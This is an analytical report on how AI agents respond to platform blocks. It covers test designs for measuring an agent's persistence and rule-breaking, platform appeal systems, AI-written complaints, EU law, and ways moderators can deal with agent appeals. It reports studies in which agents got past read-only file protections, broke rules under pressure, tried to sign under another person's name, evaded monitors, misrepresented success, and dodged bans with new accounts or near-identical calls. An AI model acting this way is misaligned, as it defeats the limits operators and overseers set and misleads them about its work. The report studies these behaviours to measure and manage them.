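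Withdrawing the task is a form of outcome devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to do this with a language model. The experimenter can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, or set the outcome's reward to zero without saying so. Only an agent still learning from rewards could notice the unannounced change, so a block test would normally tell the agent. Having someone else publish the article is a cleaner test than having the operator cancel the task, because a cancellation also changes the agent's instructions.

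An agent that carries on after its task is complete may simply have lost track of its progress. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, agents often tried to repeat operations that the system had already accepted as complete. One agent received confirmation on day 7 and reused the same authorisation on days 7, 9 and 13. The researchers could check for this by asking a separate copy of the agent whether the article still needs publishing. If the copy says yes, the original agent's persistence does not show a habit or a standing goal.

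An agent's response to a block can depend heavily on how clear the rule is. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave coding agents a task that required changing a read-only file. Without an explicit rule, the three models tried to get past the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, perhaps because they took it for a mistake. When the project's instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 runs. A test without the explicit rule would have made all three models look similarly defiant.

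Where a rule appears also affects how often agents break it. Lee and colleagues tested the same rule in an internal document and in the user's request. When pressed to finish, agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it was in the document and in 8.5% when it was in the request. The agents had nearly always received the text of the rule before they acted, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. A block notice is more like the document, since the agent finds it on the site. A test that put the notice in the operator's instructions would probably make agents look more obedient than they are.

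A clear notice also needs to give a reason. In Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues' *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents repeated blocked calls less often when a denial named the broken rule and included a hint than when it only said the call had not gone through. A test of clarity alone would have to keep such hints the same in both versions of the notice.

When a run in *Unfinished-Bench* grew long, the model summarised the earlier conversation, but the software kept the first message, which contained the task. In a similar block test, the agent could lose the notice of the block by accident and still have the task. Researchers should check that the summary includes the notice before they count a later edit as persistence.

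Real agents often have both automatic retries and an operator urging them to continue, so a test has to vary the two separately. Lee and colleagues combined them in a third of their runs, where the agent was told not to stop until the task was done and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. Across 12 models, this raised violations of rules in documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. About half of the added violations, counting both kinds of rule, came before the software had sent any reminder, so the initial instructions probably caused much of the increase. A reminder with no instruction in it made no significant difference in 23 of 24 comparisons, which also suggests that being told to continue matters more than being restarted.

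The operator can also decide in advance how an agent should respond to a block. *AC4A* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may access, lets the system prompt set whether, after a denial, an agent asks for permission, skips the action or retries. Two agents with the same model and task could therefore respond quite differently to a block.

Testing every combination of the seven comparisons would take 128 (2⁷) versions, or 2,560 runs per model at 20 runs per version. Changing one condition at a time would take only eight versions, but it would miss some effects, such as urging that makes a difference only when the rule is vague.

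### Working out the most likely explanation

Bayes' rule combines an initial estimate of how likely each explanation is with how well that explanation predicts the evidence. Suppose an agent is blocked from a site and then returns by a new route. Before the return, an observer assigns these invented probabilities: a 20% chance that the agent's own goal drives its behaviour, a 50% chance that it is in a retry loop and a 30% chance that its operator is directing it.

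| Explanation | Initial estimate | Chance of a return by a new route | Estimate after the return | Chance that logs show no operator message | Estimate after the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's goal | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Retry loop | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Operator's direction | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

For the first update, the observer multiplies each initial estimate by the chance of a return, which gives 0.12, 0.025 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.325, gives 0.37, 0.08 and 0.55.

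The agent's return nearly rules out a retry loop, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's own goal from the operator's direction, because it is equally likely under either explanation. The operator's direction therefore remains one and a half times as likely as the agent's goal. The logs can distinguish the two, since an operator who directs the return would usually leave a message.

That last step depends on how often an operator could direct the agent without leaving a message in those logs. An operator might register the account by hand or edit a file that the logs do not cover. If the chance of an operator leaving no message were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the final estimates would be about 0.50 for the agent's goal, 0.10 for a retry loop and 0.40 for the operator. The calculation also treats the return and the missing message as independent under each explanation, which would be wrong if operators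 who find new routes are also better at hiding their involvement.

Even an estimate of 0.73 covers both a task goal and a standing goal, which the comparison with a completed task could separate.

### Purpose and rule-breaking

Since an appeal can show as much purpose as a second account, a single score for persistence would either treat the two alike or make the rule-abiding agent look less purposeful. It is better to have one score for goal-directedness and another for rule-breaking. A simple pair would be

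purpose = P(continues | article still wanted) − P(continues | someone else has published it)

rule-breaking = share of runs with a forbidden act after the notice, while the article is still wanted

Four imaginary agents show how these scores differ.

| Agent | Continues while the article is wanted | Continues after someone else publishes it | Purpose | Rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files careful appeals | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0 |
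| Opens new accounts | 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Resubmits the same edit | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Stops at once | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The purpose score covers only the task goal. An agent with a strong standing goal, such as defending its own work, might continue in both conditions and score 0. The number of distinct routes it tries would help to distinguish it from an agent stuck in a retry loop. A score of 0 for an agent that stops doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

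*Unfinished-Bench* measures only the second of these scores. GLM 5.3 broke rules in documents in 1.0% of runs even when pressed to finish, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. This doesn't establish that GLM 5.3 was less goal-directed, because it had nobody to appeal to and so no permitted way to show that it still had the goal of finishing.

Rule-breaking is easier to score, but the evaluator first has to establish which rule applied. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) provides a rubric for cases where users press an agent to break a policy. The evaluator looks for a clear rule and leaves the run unscored if there is none. Otherwise, the evaluator separates violations from unrelated errors. In a block test, failed attempts should also count. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that tried to sign a form under another person's name, but the tool stopped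 it. A score based only on what changed on the server would have missed that attempt if the agent had then given up.

### What could distort the scores

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Before the block test, researchers could therefore check that the agent can fill in an appeal form or register an account when allowed to. Lee and colleagues ran a version of each task in which the action was allowed. The model gpt-oss-20b acted least often in that version too, so some of its apparent obedience was failure to do the task.

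A goal can also be present inside a model that fails to act on it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), researchers gave models false starts on a program-writing task and measured how often the models recovered. Sometimes the researchers could read the next step of the plan from a model's internal activity even though the model did not carry it out. Such measurements could help researchers interpret a low score, at least for models whose internals they can inspect.

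Agents may also behave differently if they recognise the site as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the AISI incident because it recognised the simulation too often. Lim and Neo reduced this problem by cutting off records of real coding sessions partway through and having another model write the next user messages and tool results. A judge rated these continuations about as realistic as the original sessions and clearly more so than scenarios written from scratch. In five of 900 runs, a model voiced some suspicion that it was being tested, but no model said outright that it was.

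A block test could likewise begin with the record of a real editing session and add the block at a natural point. But the model would then have to continue work that another model began, and it might notice. Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Some agents never reached the situation that Lim and Neo wanted to test, because the model playing the user was told not to push too hard.

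To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of return from 30% to 20%, researchers need about 290 runs in each condition. Those runs should cover many scenarios, because repeating one would mostly show how agents respond to that particular site and rule. Lee and colleagues ran many scenarios once in each condition and compared the matching runs. In 439 pairs, the agent broke the rule only when pressed to finish. Their overall rates imply that in roughly 85 other pairs it did so only when not pressed, so a single pair shows little about the effect of pressure.

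### Training against the measure

A published measure can also change what developers train for. Everitt and colleagues warn that an easy measure of goal-directedness could help developers increase it. A measure of persistence after a block might instead lead them to reduce it, because they would want to avoid headlines about agents that evade bans. If they trained a model to score well, it might learn to respect blocks in general, or only to avoid the acts the test counts.

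Training affects whether agents stop. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that refused when it had no answer. Three agents said they did not know in 83.7% of cases on average, up from 24.4%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded the answer "unknown", did so in under 1% of cases. If training can keep an agent from stopping, it can presumably also make one stop without changing its goal.

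That would not be bad in itself, since a moderator should hope for an agent that accepts a block even when it still wants its article published. The danger is that an observer takes the low score as evidence that the goal is gone and gives the agent more freedom elsewhere. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the model was banned from repeating a call exactly, so it made nearly the same call in a form that the ban did not cover. That ban came from software rather than training, but a model trained against a fixed list of forbidden routes might do something similar.

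Researchers could keep some sites, routes and notices out of training and test the agent on them later. If it stops at blocks on familiar sites but evades them on unfamiliar ones, it has probably learned to stop only in cases like those it was trained on. Researchers could also lift a block after the agent has stopped. If the agent goes straight back to the article it was blocked from, without a new request, it probably kept its task goal while blocked.

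### What a platform can learn from its own logs

A platform sees every attempt on its own site, including the wording and timing of each appeal. It usually can't see the agent's instructions, the agent's memory, the operator's messages or what the agent does elsewhere. In the Bayesian example, unless the operator shared the agent's logs, the platform couldn't refine the estimates it reached after the agent returned, and the operator's direction would remain the most likely explanation.

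A platform can still make some of these comparisons. It could vary the wording of its block notices at random and compare how agents respond. After an outage, it can compare how the same kinds of accounts respond to errors and to blocks. It can also check whether a blocked agent keeps asking for its article after another editor has published one. Withholding appeals from some users as an experiment would be unfair, but a platform that introduces a new appeal form could compare responses in the months before and after.

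Before blaming an agent for repeated attempts, the platform should check that the agent received the block notice. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) likewise separates signs of a problem in the environment, such as missing information, from signs of a problem in the agent, such as calling the same failed tool again and again.

Real logs record agents doing real work, so evaluation awareness is much less of a problem. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and misrepresentation of success at a similar rate. At a rate of 2%, a site that blocks 50 agents a year should expect about one case, so smaller sites would have to pool their records to learn much.

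Survival curves from a platform's logs will also tend to fall too fast, because an agent whose account goes quiet may not have stopped. It may have moved to another site or returned under a name that nobody has connected to the first, as happens with banned people. A platform can count forbidden acts on its own pages fairly well, but it is more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long agents persist.

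## How do appeal systems work, and what do automated appeals change?

An appeal is the one kind of persistence after enforcement that platforms invite, partly to find their own mistakes. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) quotes a Reddit moderator who admits that some bans happen because moderators "simply did not get the joke". An appeal also lets users learn which rule they broke and why it exists, and show that they will follow it in future. Wikipedia often lifts a block once a user has shown this.

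These purposes require different evidence. To correct a mistake, a moderator needs facts about what happened, and it matters little who writes them down. Judging whether someone will comply requires evidence about that person, and much of it has come from the effort and thought they put into the appeal. Machine-written appeals should therefore weaken evidence about the person much more than evidence about what happened.

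### Asking more of people who appeal

Atreja and colleagues interviewed nine moderators who together ran more than 100 Reddit communities, then interviewed three of the moderators again about ban appeals. They then designed a new appeal process with the team that runs r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million members.

The moderators usually began by checking a banned user's history elsewhere on Reddit. If they didn't learn enough from it, they asked the user to explain the ban. They were more likely to readmit people who apologised, described the circumstances and understood the rule. Reviewing an appeal took far more work than writing one, since an appeal might be a single sentence. Some users also sent abusive replies. One moderator had started asking for at least 200 words as a sign of good faith. But the moderators still wanted to talk to users and make each decision themselves,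 because an automatic filter might reject someone who had only quoted a slur to ask what was wrong with it.

The result, AppealMod, is a bot that puts a form between the user and the moderators. When a banned user writes in, the bot hides the conversation from the moderators and replies with a link. The form asks the user to:

- copy the reason given in the ban notice
- describe what they did and the circumstances
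- say how they will avoid doing it again
- explain the rule in their own words
- pick which of five comments the community should allow

Once the user submits the form, the conversation appears in the moderators' inbox with the answers attached, and a moderator decides the appeal. The researchers added the copying step after a three-week pilot. Of the 34 users who completed the form in the pilot, 11 wrote that they didn't know the reason for their ban, although it was in the notice.

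### Four months on r/pics

Between April and August 2022, 880 users appealed permanent bans from r/pics. The researchers randomly assigned each to Reddit's usual process or to the form.

| | Usual process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals the moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals the moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
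| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |

About 70% of the users who got the form never completed it, although the median completion time was under five minutes. Of the users who got the form, 57 had opened with a toxic message, and 52 of them gave up before a moderator saw it. Software scored the toxicity, and it sometimes misjudged an apology that quoted the original insult. Appeals that reached moderators through the form succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 11% without it. Moderators also answered 80% of the form appeals they saw, compared with 60% of those made without the form.

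To test whether the form deterred users with weaker appeals, Atreja and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the opening message alone. Users wrote that message before they knew about the form, so the form could not have affected it. Users whose predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher had 40% higher odds of completing the form.

The form's effect on the number of bans lifted is uncertain. The difference between 48 and 42 is not statistically significant (p = 0.547), and with so few successes, the data fit anything from a fall of about 40% in the success rate to a rise of nearly 30%. The form discouraged some users and gave moderators more information about the rest, so it could have driven away some deserving people while helping others make a better case. The researchers suggest that users whose first language isn't English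 may have found the form harder to complete. They didn't track what happened to those who gave up, some of whom may have opened a new account instead.

None of the 90 users whose bans the moderators lifted received another ban during the experiment. That is encouraging, but the experiment randomised only the form, and moderators chose whom to readmit, so the result doesn't establish whether a successful appeal makes people behave better. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's study of Wikipedia also left that question open.

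### Why effort worked as a filter

A simple model explains most of the sorting. Someone will complete a form if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the appeal succeeds, V is what a return is worth to that person and c is the cost of the form. We can measure V and c in minutes of effort. A sincere user who would spend an hour to get back in, and has a 30% chance, should be willing to spend up to 18 minutes. Someone who mainly wants to insult a moderator might value a return at 20 minutes and have a 5% chance, so anything over one minute is too much. A five-minute form keeps the first person and loses the second.

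The form may also take less effort for sincere users, because they already have something to say and the moderators would have asked for most of it anyway.

If a language model cuts the effort to a few seconds, both people complete the form. Atreja and colleagues used open questions because regret is harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box. They also assumed that spam bots could not complete the form, since a person had to fill it in by hand. Their experiment ended about three months before the release of ChatGPT. An agent with a web browser can now copy the reason for a ban, restate a rule and pick out the acceptable comments. If every user in the r/pics experiment had answered that way, moderators would have had to review all 442 appeals. Only about a tenth of those deserved to succeed, but nearly all would have seemed sincere.

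One of the moderators had a similar worry, saying that if people work out which answers an automated system accepts, "the value of the investigation is diminished".

A longer appeal form would probably make things worse. Each extra question takes up more of a person's time but takes an agent almost no effort, so the form would mostly turn away people who write their own appeals. Requirements that don't involve writing would work better against agents. Atreja and colleagues mention the online community MetaFilter, which charged new members five dollars and made them wait before posting. A fee for appeals would deter agents that file hundreds of them, but it would also make people pay to have the platform's mistakes corrected.

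More people also appeal when writing an appeal takes less effort. Reddit's moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users in 2021, and Atreja and colleagues calculate that if 5% appealed, moderators would face roughly 250,000 appeals. If half appealed, moderators would face about 2.5 million.

Completing an appeal form takes an agent very little effort, so it is weaker evidence of a goal than it would be for a person. The same is true of opening a second account.

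### Are AI-written complaints already a burden?

Ombudsmen, tribunals and public offices have published more figures on this than social platforms have. Their evidence is mostly about people who use AI to write complaints, rather than automated systems that file their own, but the effect on whoever reads the complaints should be similar.

The researcher Chris Schmitz calls the trend *agentic flooding*. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Schmitz examined 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, submissions were roughly flat until 2022 and then rose at an increasing rate. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman, for example, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but Schmitz does not claim they caused the rise.

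Other bodies report similar increases:

- Claims against employers in UK employment tribunals rose by 39% in a year, and the backlog grew by 55% to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Judges there warn that AI is making submissions more numerous and more complex.
- In the first three months of 2026, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority took in over 30,000 complaints, 23% more than a year earlier, as it told Capital Brief.
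- Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period in 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI as one cause alongside housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from AI. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad rise, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. An American study that Rosenbaum cites measured AI use more directly, finding signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That figure doesn't show how many of those people would have complained without AI.

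AI tools can also add to the workload by referring people to a complaints office, even when they don't write the complaints. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help (European Ombudsman, 2026). Its inquiries rose much less, from 415 to 492, so the rate fell from about 18 to 14 inquiries per 100 complaints. Chatbots may be sending the office more people whom it can't help, though limited staff time could also explain the drop.

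The length of complaints may be a bigger problem than their number. A November 2026 Guardian report, summarised in 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), quotes an association of local government lawyers as saying most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. By comparison, Transport for London's record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26 were only 5% above the previous peak. Some letters cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to check whether the letters contain a real grievance. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* says the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service also reports delays from complaints that cite invented laws.

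Some British bodies have responded with word limits or fixed templates. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. The Irish ombudsman's *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* asks people for a clear and simple account in their own words. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) suggests instead that agencies give complainants a chatbot prompt that asks for a short, plain complaint saying what happened and what the person wants.

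The Australian approach seems more realistic, because people who struggle to write formal letters have good reason to keep using AI. It also helps correct mistakes, since a short statement of facts is enough for that. None of these measures makes effort a sign of sincerity again, and an automated appellant could easily meet any word limit.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets minimum standards for appeals, so platforms that operate there can't close their appeal forms when they receive too many appeals. The act exempts micro and small enterprises from most of these standards unless they run a very large platform.

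The appeal process begins with a notice. A platform that restricts someone's content or account has to tell them the facts it relied on, the rule or law it applied, any automated tools it used, and how to challenge the decision.

Article 20 then gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge, about removed content, suspended accounts and lost income from posts, among other things. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for its answer. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means".

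This rule allows a platform to sort complaints or draft replies with AI, and the word "supervision" doesn't clearly require a person to study every case from the beginning. But the rule creates an imbalance that Atreja and colleagues would recognise, because software can produce a complaint at almost no cost while the platform has to pay people to help answer it.

Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified independent body. This costs the user little or nothing, and a user who loses has to cover the platform's costs only if the user clearly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and its decision is not binding. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been settled, which gives it some protection against repeated disputes.

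The main protection against abuse is in Article 23. After a warning, platforms must stop processing complaints for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. They have to judge each case separately, considering:

- how many unfounded complaints the person sent in a given period
- what share of all their complaints these made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
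- what the person intended, where it is possible to tell

Under this rule, a platform could easily suspend a program that sends the same empty complaint forty times, but it would be much harder to suspend one that sends forty different complaints citing plausible facts, because someone has to check the facts before calling a complaint manifestly unfounded. Platforms would find it even harder to establish intention, since they rarely see an agent's instructions.

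The law grants these rights to recipients of a service. Article 3, as quoted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, defines a recipient as "any natural or legal person" who uses the service. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties. An AI agent is neither a human nor such an organisation, so on a plain reading any right to complain belongs to its operator.

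### How often do appeals succeed?

EU users who appeal content moderation decisions often win. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. The two figures cover different platforms and periods, so they don't show that the rate is rising.

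Appeals Centre Europe, an outside appeals body, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
| For the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of these cases, but mostly by default. They won 59% of the cases in which the centre could review the content. Users did worst when they disputed account suspensions, which most resemble the blocks that agents face. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of those. The centre's decisions took 65 days on average.

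People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so a high reversal rate among appeals does not mean that platforms get the same share of all their decisions wrong. For the same reason, automated appeals can lower the reversal rate while exposing more mistakes. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 60 people appeal, including 24 of those it banned wrongly, and reviewers always decide correctly, the reversal rate is 40%. If software instead files an appeal for everyone, the rate falls to 5% because most of the added appeals are unfounded, but reviewers find all 50 mistakes instead of 24.

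Reviewers used to find one mistake for every 2.5 appeals, but now have to read about 36 additional appeals to find each additional mistake. Whether the extra corrections justify the extra work depends on how much harm a wrongful ban does and how quickly reviewers can check the facts.

### When automated systems ban the wrong people

A wrongful ban can do great harm. In March 2026, Meta marked Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. She and her husband used the accounts, which had almost a million followers, for their business teaching English. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. The couple work from Portugal, so EU law should have let them take the case to an outside body, although those bodies seldom see the content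 behind a suspension.

Meta had said that month that it would give AI a larger role in both enforcement and appeals. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking it to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that the five bans The New York Times asked about came from its older tools. If the new tools are that much better, they should reduce wrongful bans, but they would still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that human staff make, and the users affected would still need a way to contest them.

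Persistence after enforcement can come from someone who is in the right as easily as from a determined rule-breaker. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. An observer who knew only that the accounts' owner kept trying new routes might have thought she was a rule-breaker.

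Google made a similar mistake in November 2026, when it disabled the account of a developer named Noah as he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its coding app. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google blamed a false alarm in its anti-hijacking systems and said the ban was unrelated to his use of AI. He got the account back within a day, after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had stepped in, whereas most people in his position have only the appeal form.

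Nothing suggests that Google or Meta mistook any of these people for bots, but bot detectors are bound to wrongly flag some people too. Even a low error rate can affect many people when most accounts belong to humans. Suppose AI agents run 10,000 of a site's million accounts, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human accounts. It would flag 9,500 agent accounts and 9,900 human ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be human.

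Those 9,900 people would have to prove that they are human, and a well-written appeal is no longer proof and may even count against them. Ombudsman Western Australia lists formal language, a rigid structure and repeated phrases as possible signs of AI text, but many careful people write this way too. People who aren't fluent in English may also have used AI to write an honest appeal. A moderator who rejected every appeal that sounded machine-written would turn away some of the people who most need to appeal.

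After the November incident, Google said it would let many more users recover suspended accounts with a code sent by text message. This takes a person a minute and doesn't depend on how well they write. Entering the code proves only that someone controls a phone number, which an operator could lend to an agent. But recovering a thousand accounts this way might require many numbers.

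## How should a moderator treat an appeal from an AI agent?

A moderator who suspects that an AI agent wrote an appeal has to decide whether to answer the agent, its operator or nobody. Some people would deal only with the operator, and others would judge the appeal on its merits, whoever wrote it. Moderators could also give every blocked account one short hearing, or let agents take part openly through registered accounts.

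### Answering only the operator

Wikipedia's bot policy comes closest to ruling out appeals from agents. Under its 2024 version, a bot's account is an alternative account of its operator, who should not use it to reply to messages about the bot. An agent's appeal would therefore count as its operator's and should come from the operator's main account.

The best argument for this approach is that only the operator can fix the problem for good, by rewriting the instructions, removing a tool or switching the agent off. The approach also protects volunteers' time, because an agent could argue without stopping. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Ilyas Lebleu, who blocked TomWikiAssist, as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

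But the operator may be unknown or ignore messages, and refusing to read the appeal won't reveal whether the block was a mistake. The policy also allows bots to edit their own talk pages without approval if they cause no disruption, so posting an appeal there doesn't in itself violate the approval requirement.

### Judging the appeal on its merits

According to Malwarebytes, TomWikiAssist's main complaint was that editors asked who controlled it instead of evaluating its edits. The complaint has some merit, at least where a moderator misread a post.

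The Wikipedian quotes an editor who didn't care whether TomWikiAssist was a hoax. That editor would treat an agent and a person posing as one the same way. The edits do the same damage in either case, which is a good reason to use one procedure for both, though it need not be lenient.

On Wikipedia, however, the merits of an appeal depend partly on who wrote the text. Gizmodo reports that since 20 March 2026, editors may not use language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest copyedits to their own writing or to help with translation. An agent therefore can't defend its article by showing that the article is accurate. An editor quoted in Wikipedia's bot policy compares bot approval to a driving licence, because driving without one gets you into trouble even if you drive well.

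There are different reasons for keeping AI out of Wikipedia articles, and some may not last. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June that models still make things up too often to edit articles directly (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). More reliable models would weaken that objection, but not Lebleu's worry about scale. They would do even less to satisfy Barkeep49, an influential editor who told Adair that it's "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". TomWikiAssist's operator thinks the community is burying its head in the sand, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

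The March rule covers articles rather than appeals. But according to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, editors may strike out or collapse obviously machine-written comments. An editor who does this to an appeal without reading it could hide a valid point.

### One short hearing

As a compromise, a moderator can read one short appeal against each block, whoever seems to have written it, and reopen the matter only for new facts. This would still catch most mistakes, because the relevant facts usually fit into a paragraph. If an agent sends ten versions of an appeal and each takes five minutes to read, reading only one saves 45 minutes.

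The limit of one appeal has to apply to the block rather than the account. Otherwise, users could evade the limit by opening a new account. A single appeal also leaves less chance to correct a mistake by the person who reads it, so someone other than the moderator who imposed the block should read it. For most sites, one appeal per block seems the best default, because the moderator doesn't have to work out first whether the appeal comes from a machine.

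### Registered agents

Several platforms already let automated accounts take part openly. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002. Operators describe exactly what their bot will do, and a group of experienced volunteers usually watches a short trial before approving the bot. GitHub's terms, which took effect in April 2026, permit machine accounts but not automated sign-ups. Labels for automated accounts began to appear on Reddit profiles on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Mastodon has no central rulebook, so each server's administrators set their own rules.

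| Platform | What an automated account needs |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Approval for each task and a clearly marked account linked to the operator's own |
| GitHub | A human who sets it up, accepts the terms and is responsible for it; one free machine account per person |
| Reddit | An "[App]" label, which developers get by registering the account |
| Mastodon | Whatever the server requires; owners can mark an account as automated |

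On Wikipedia and GitHub, registration doesn't make the agent a member in its own right, since a person remains responsible for the account.

Registration gives honest operators a reason to disclose their agents. According to ForkLog, Lebleu pointed out that agents otherwise have an interest in hiding. If disclosure leads only to a ban, moderators will mostly be left with agents that don't disclose.

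Registration does nothing about operators who want to hide, though, and it probably would not have helped TomWikiAssist, because Wikipedia's bot policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. Such changes include correcting spelling, so they certainly include writing articles.

### Reaching the operator

Reaching an agent's operator can stop everything the operator runs, whereas blocking an account stops only one login. This matters most for large groups of agents. According to Greig, the OpenAI agents that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October had also tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. One message to OpenAI could do more to stop that than a long series of blocks.

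Under GitHub's terms, several people may direct a machine account, but its owner is ultimately responsible. Moderators can therefore ask the owner to repair the damage and change the setup without finding out who gave which instruction. They can do this without blaming anybody, so the rule need not be harsh on an owner who could not have foreseen what the agent would do.

Wikipedia's bot policy suggests that operators give other users a way to control a bot, such as a page that the bot checks before it acts. This is a better way to stop an agent than posting a text string meant to halt its model, because the operator has agreed to the signal in advance and the agent has no reason to treat it as an attack. Administrators can restrict who edits the page if people misuse it.

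If an agent names its operator, a moderator should keep the name private and ask for confirmation from the email address registered to the account. TomWikiAssist volunteered its operator's full name, and The Wikipedian points out that this created a dilemma, because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' identities and an agent might make a name up.

### Identifiers for agents and credentials for people

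With an *agent identifier*, moderators wouldn't need to ask who is responsible for an agent. In a simple version, the operator registers with an issuer and receives a cryptographic key, which the agent uses to sign its requests to websites. A website can check the signature and send complaints through the issuer without learning the operator's name. It can also ban the registration instead of a single account.

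Registering agents would reduce their operators' privacy. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records to work out what its operator reads and does. A dissident who publishes documents through an agent would have to trust the identifier's issuer to keep the registration secret. Using a different identifier on each site would make tracking harder, but then sites couldn't warn one another about a harmful agent. Registration also wouldn't stop an unregistered agent from posing as a person.

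The 2024 paper *Personhood credentials* proposes credentials that would make it harder to pose as a person. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one, and appears under a different pseudonym on each site. If a site allows one account per credential, a banned person needs somebody else's credential to return.

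A credential shows only that a person stands behind an account, not who wrote an appeal, because its holder can lend it to an agent. That may be enough to hold operators responsible. But some people lack the documents to get a credential or have good reason to distrust the issuer, and others could steal or buy credentials. A wrongful ban would also do more harm, because the person could not start again under a new name. A site that adopted credentials would therefore need a better appeal system.

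Reddit's plan intrudes less on most users' privacy. It asks an account to show that it is human only if the account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting very fast, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Help Net Security reports that users won't have to disclose their real-world identity. But a check on speed would miss agents that work at a human pace, and it might flag people who paste in text they wrote earlier.

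### Should an appeal count against the appellant?

A moderator may have reason to count an appeal against the person or agent who files it. The length of a Wikipedia block depends partly on whether the trouble is likely to recur, and an appeal can help a moderator judge that. An appellant who disputes every word of the rule and ignores the damage may well do the same thing again. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil found that Wikipedia editors who questioned moderators after a block were more likely than others to be blocked again.

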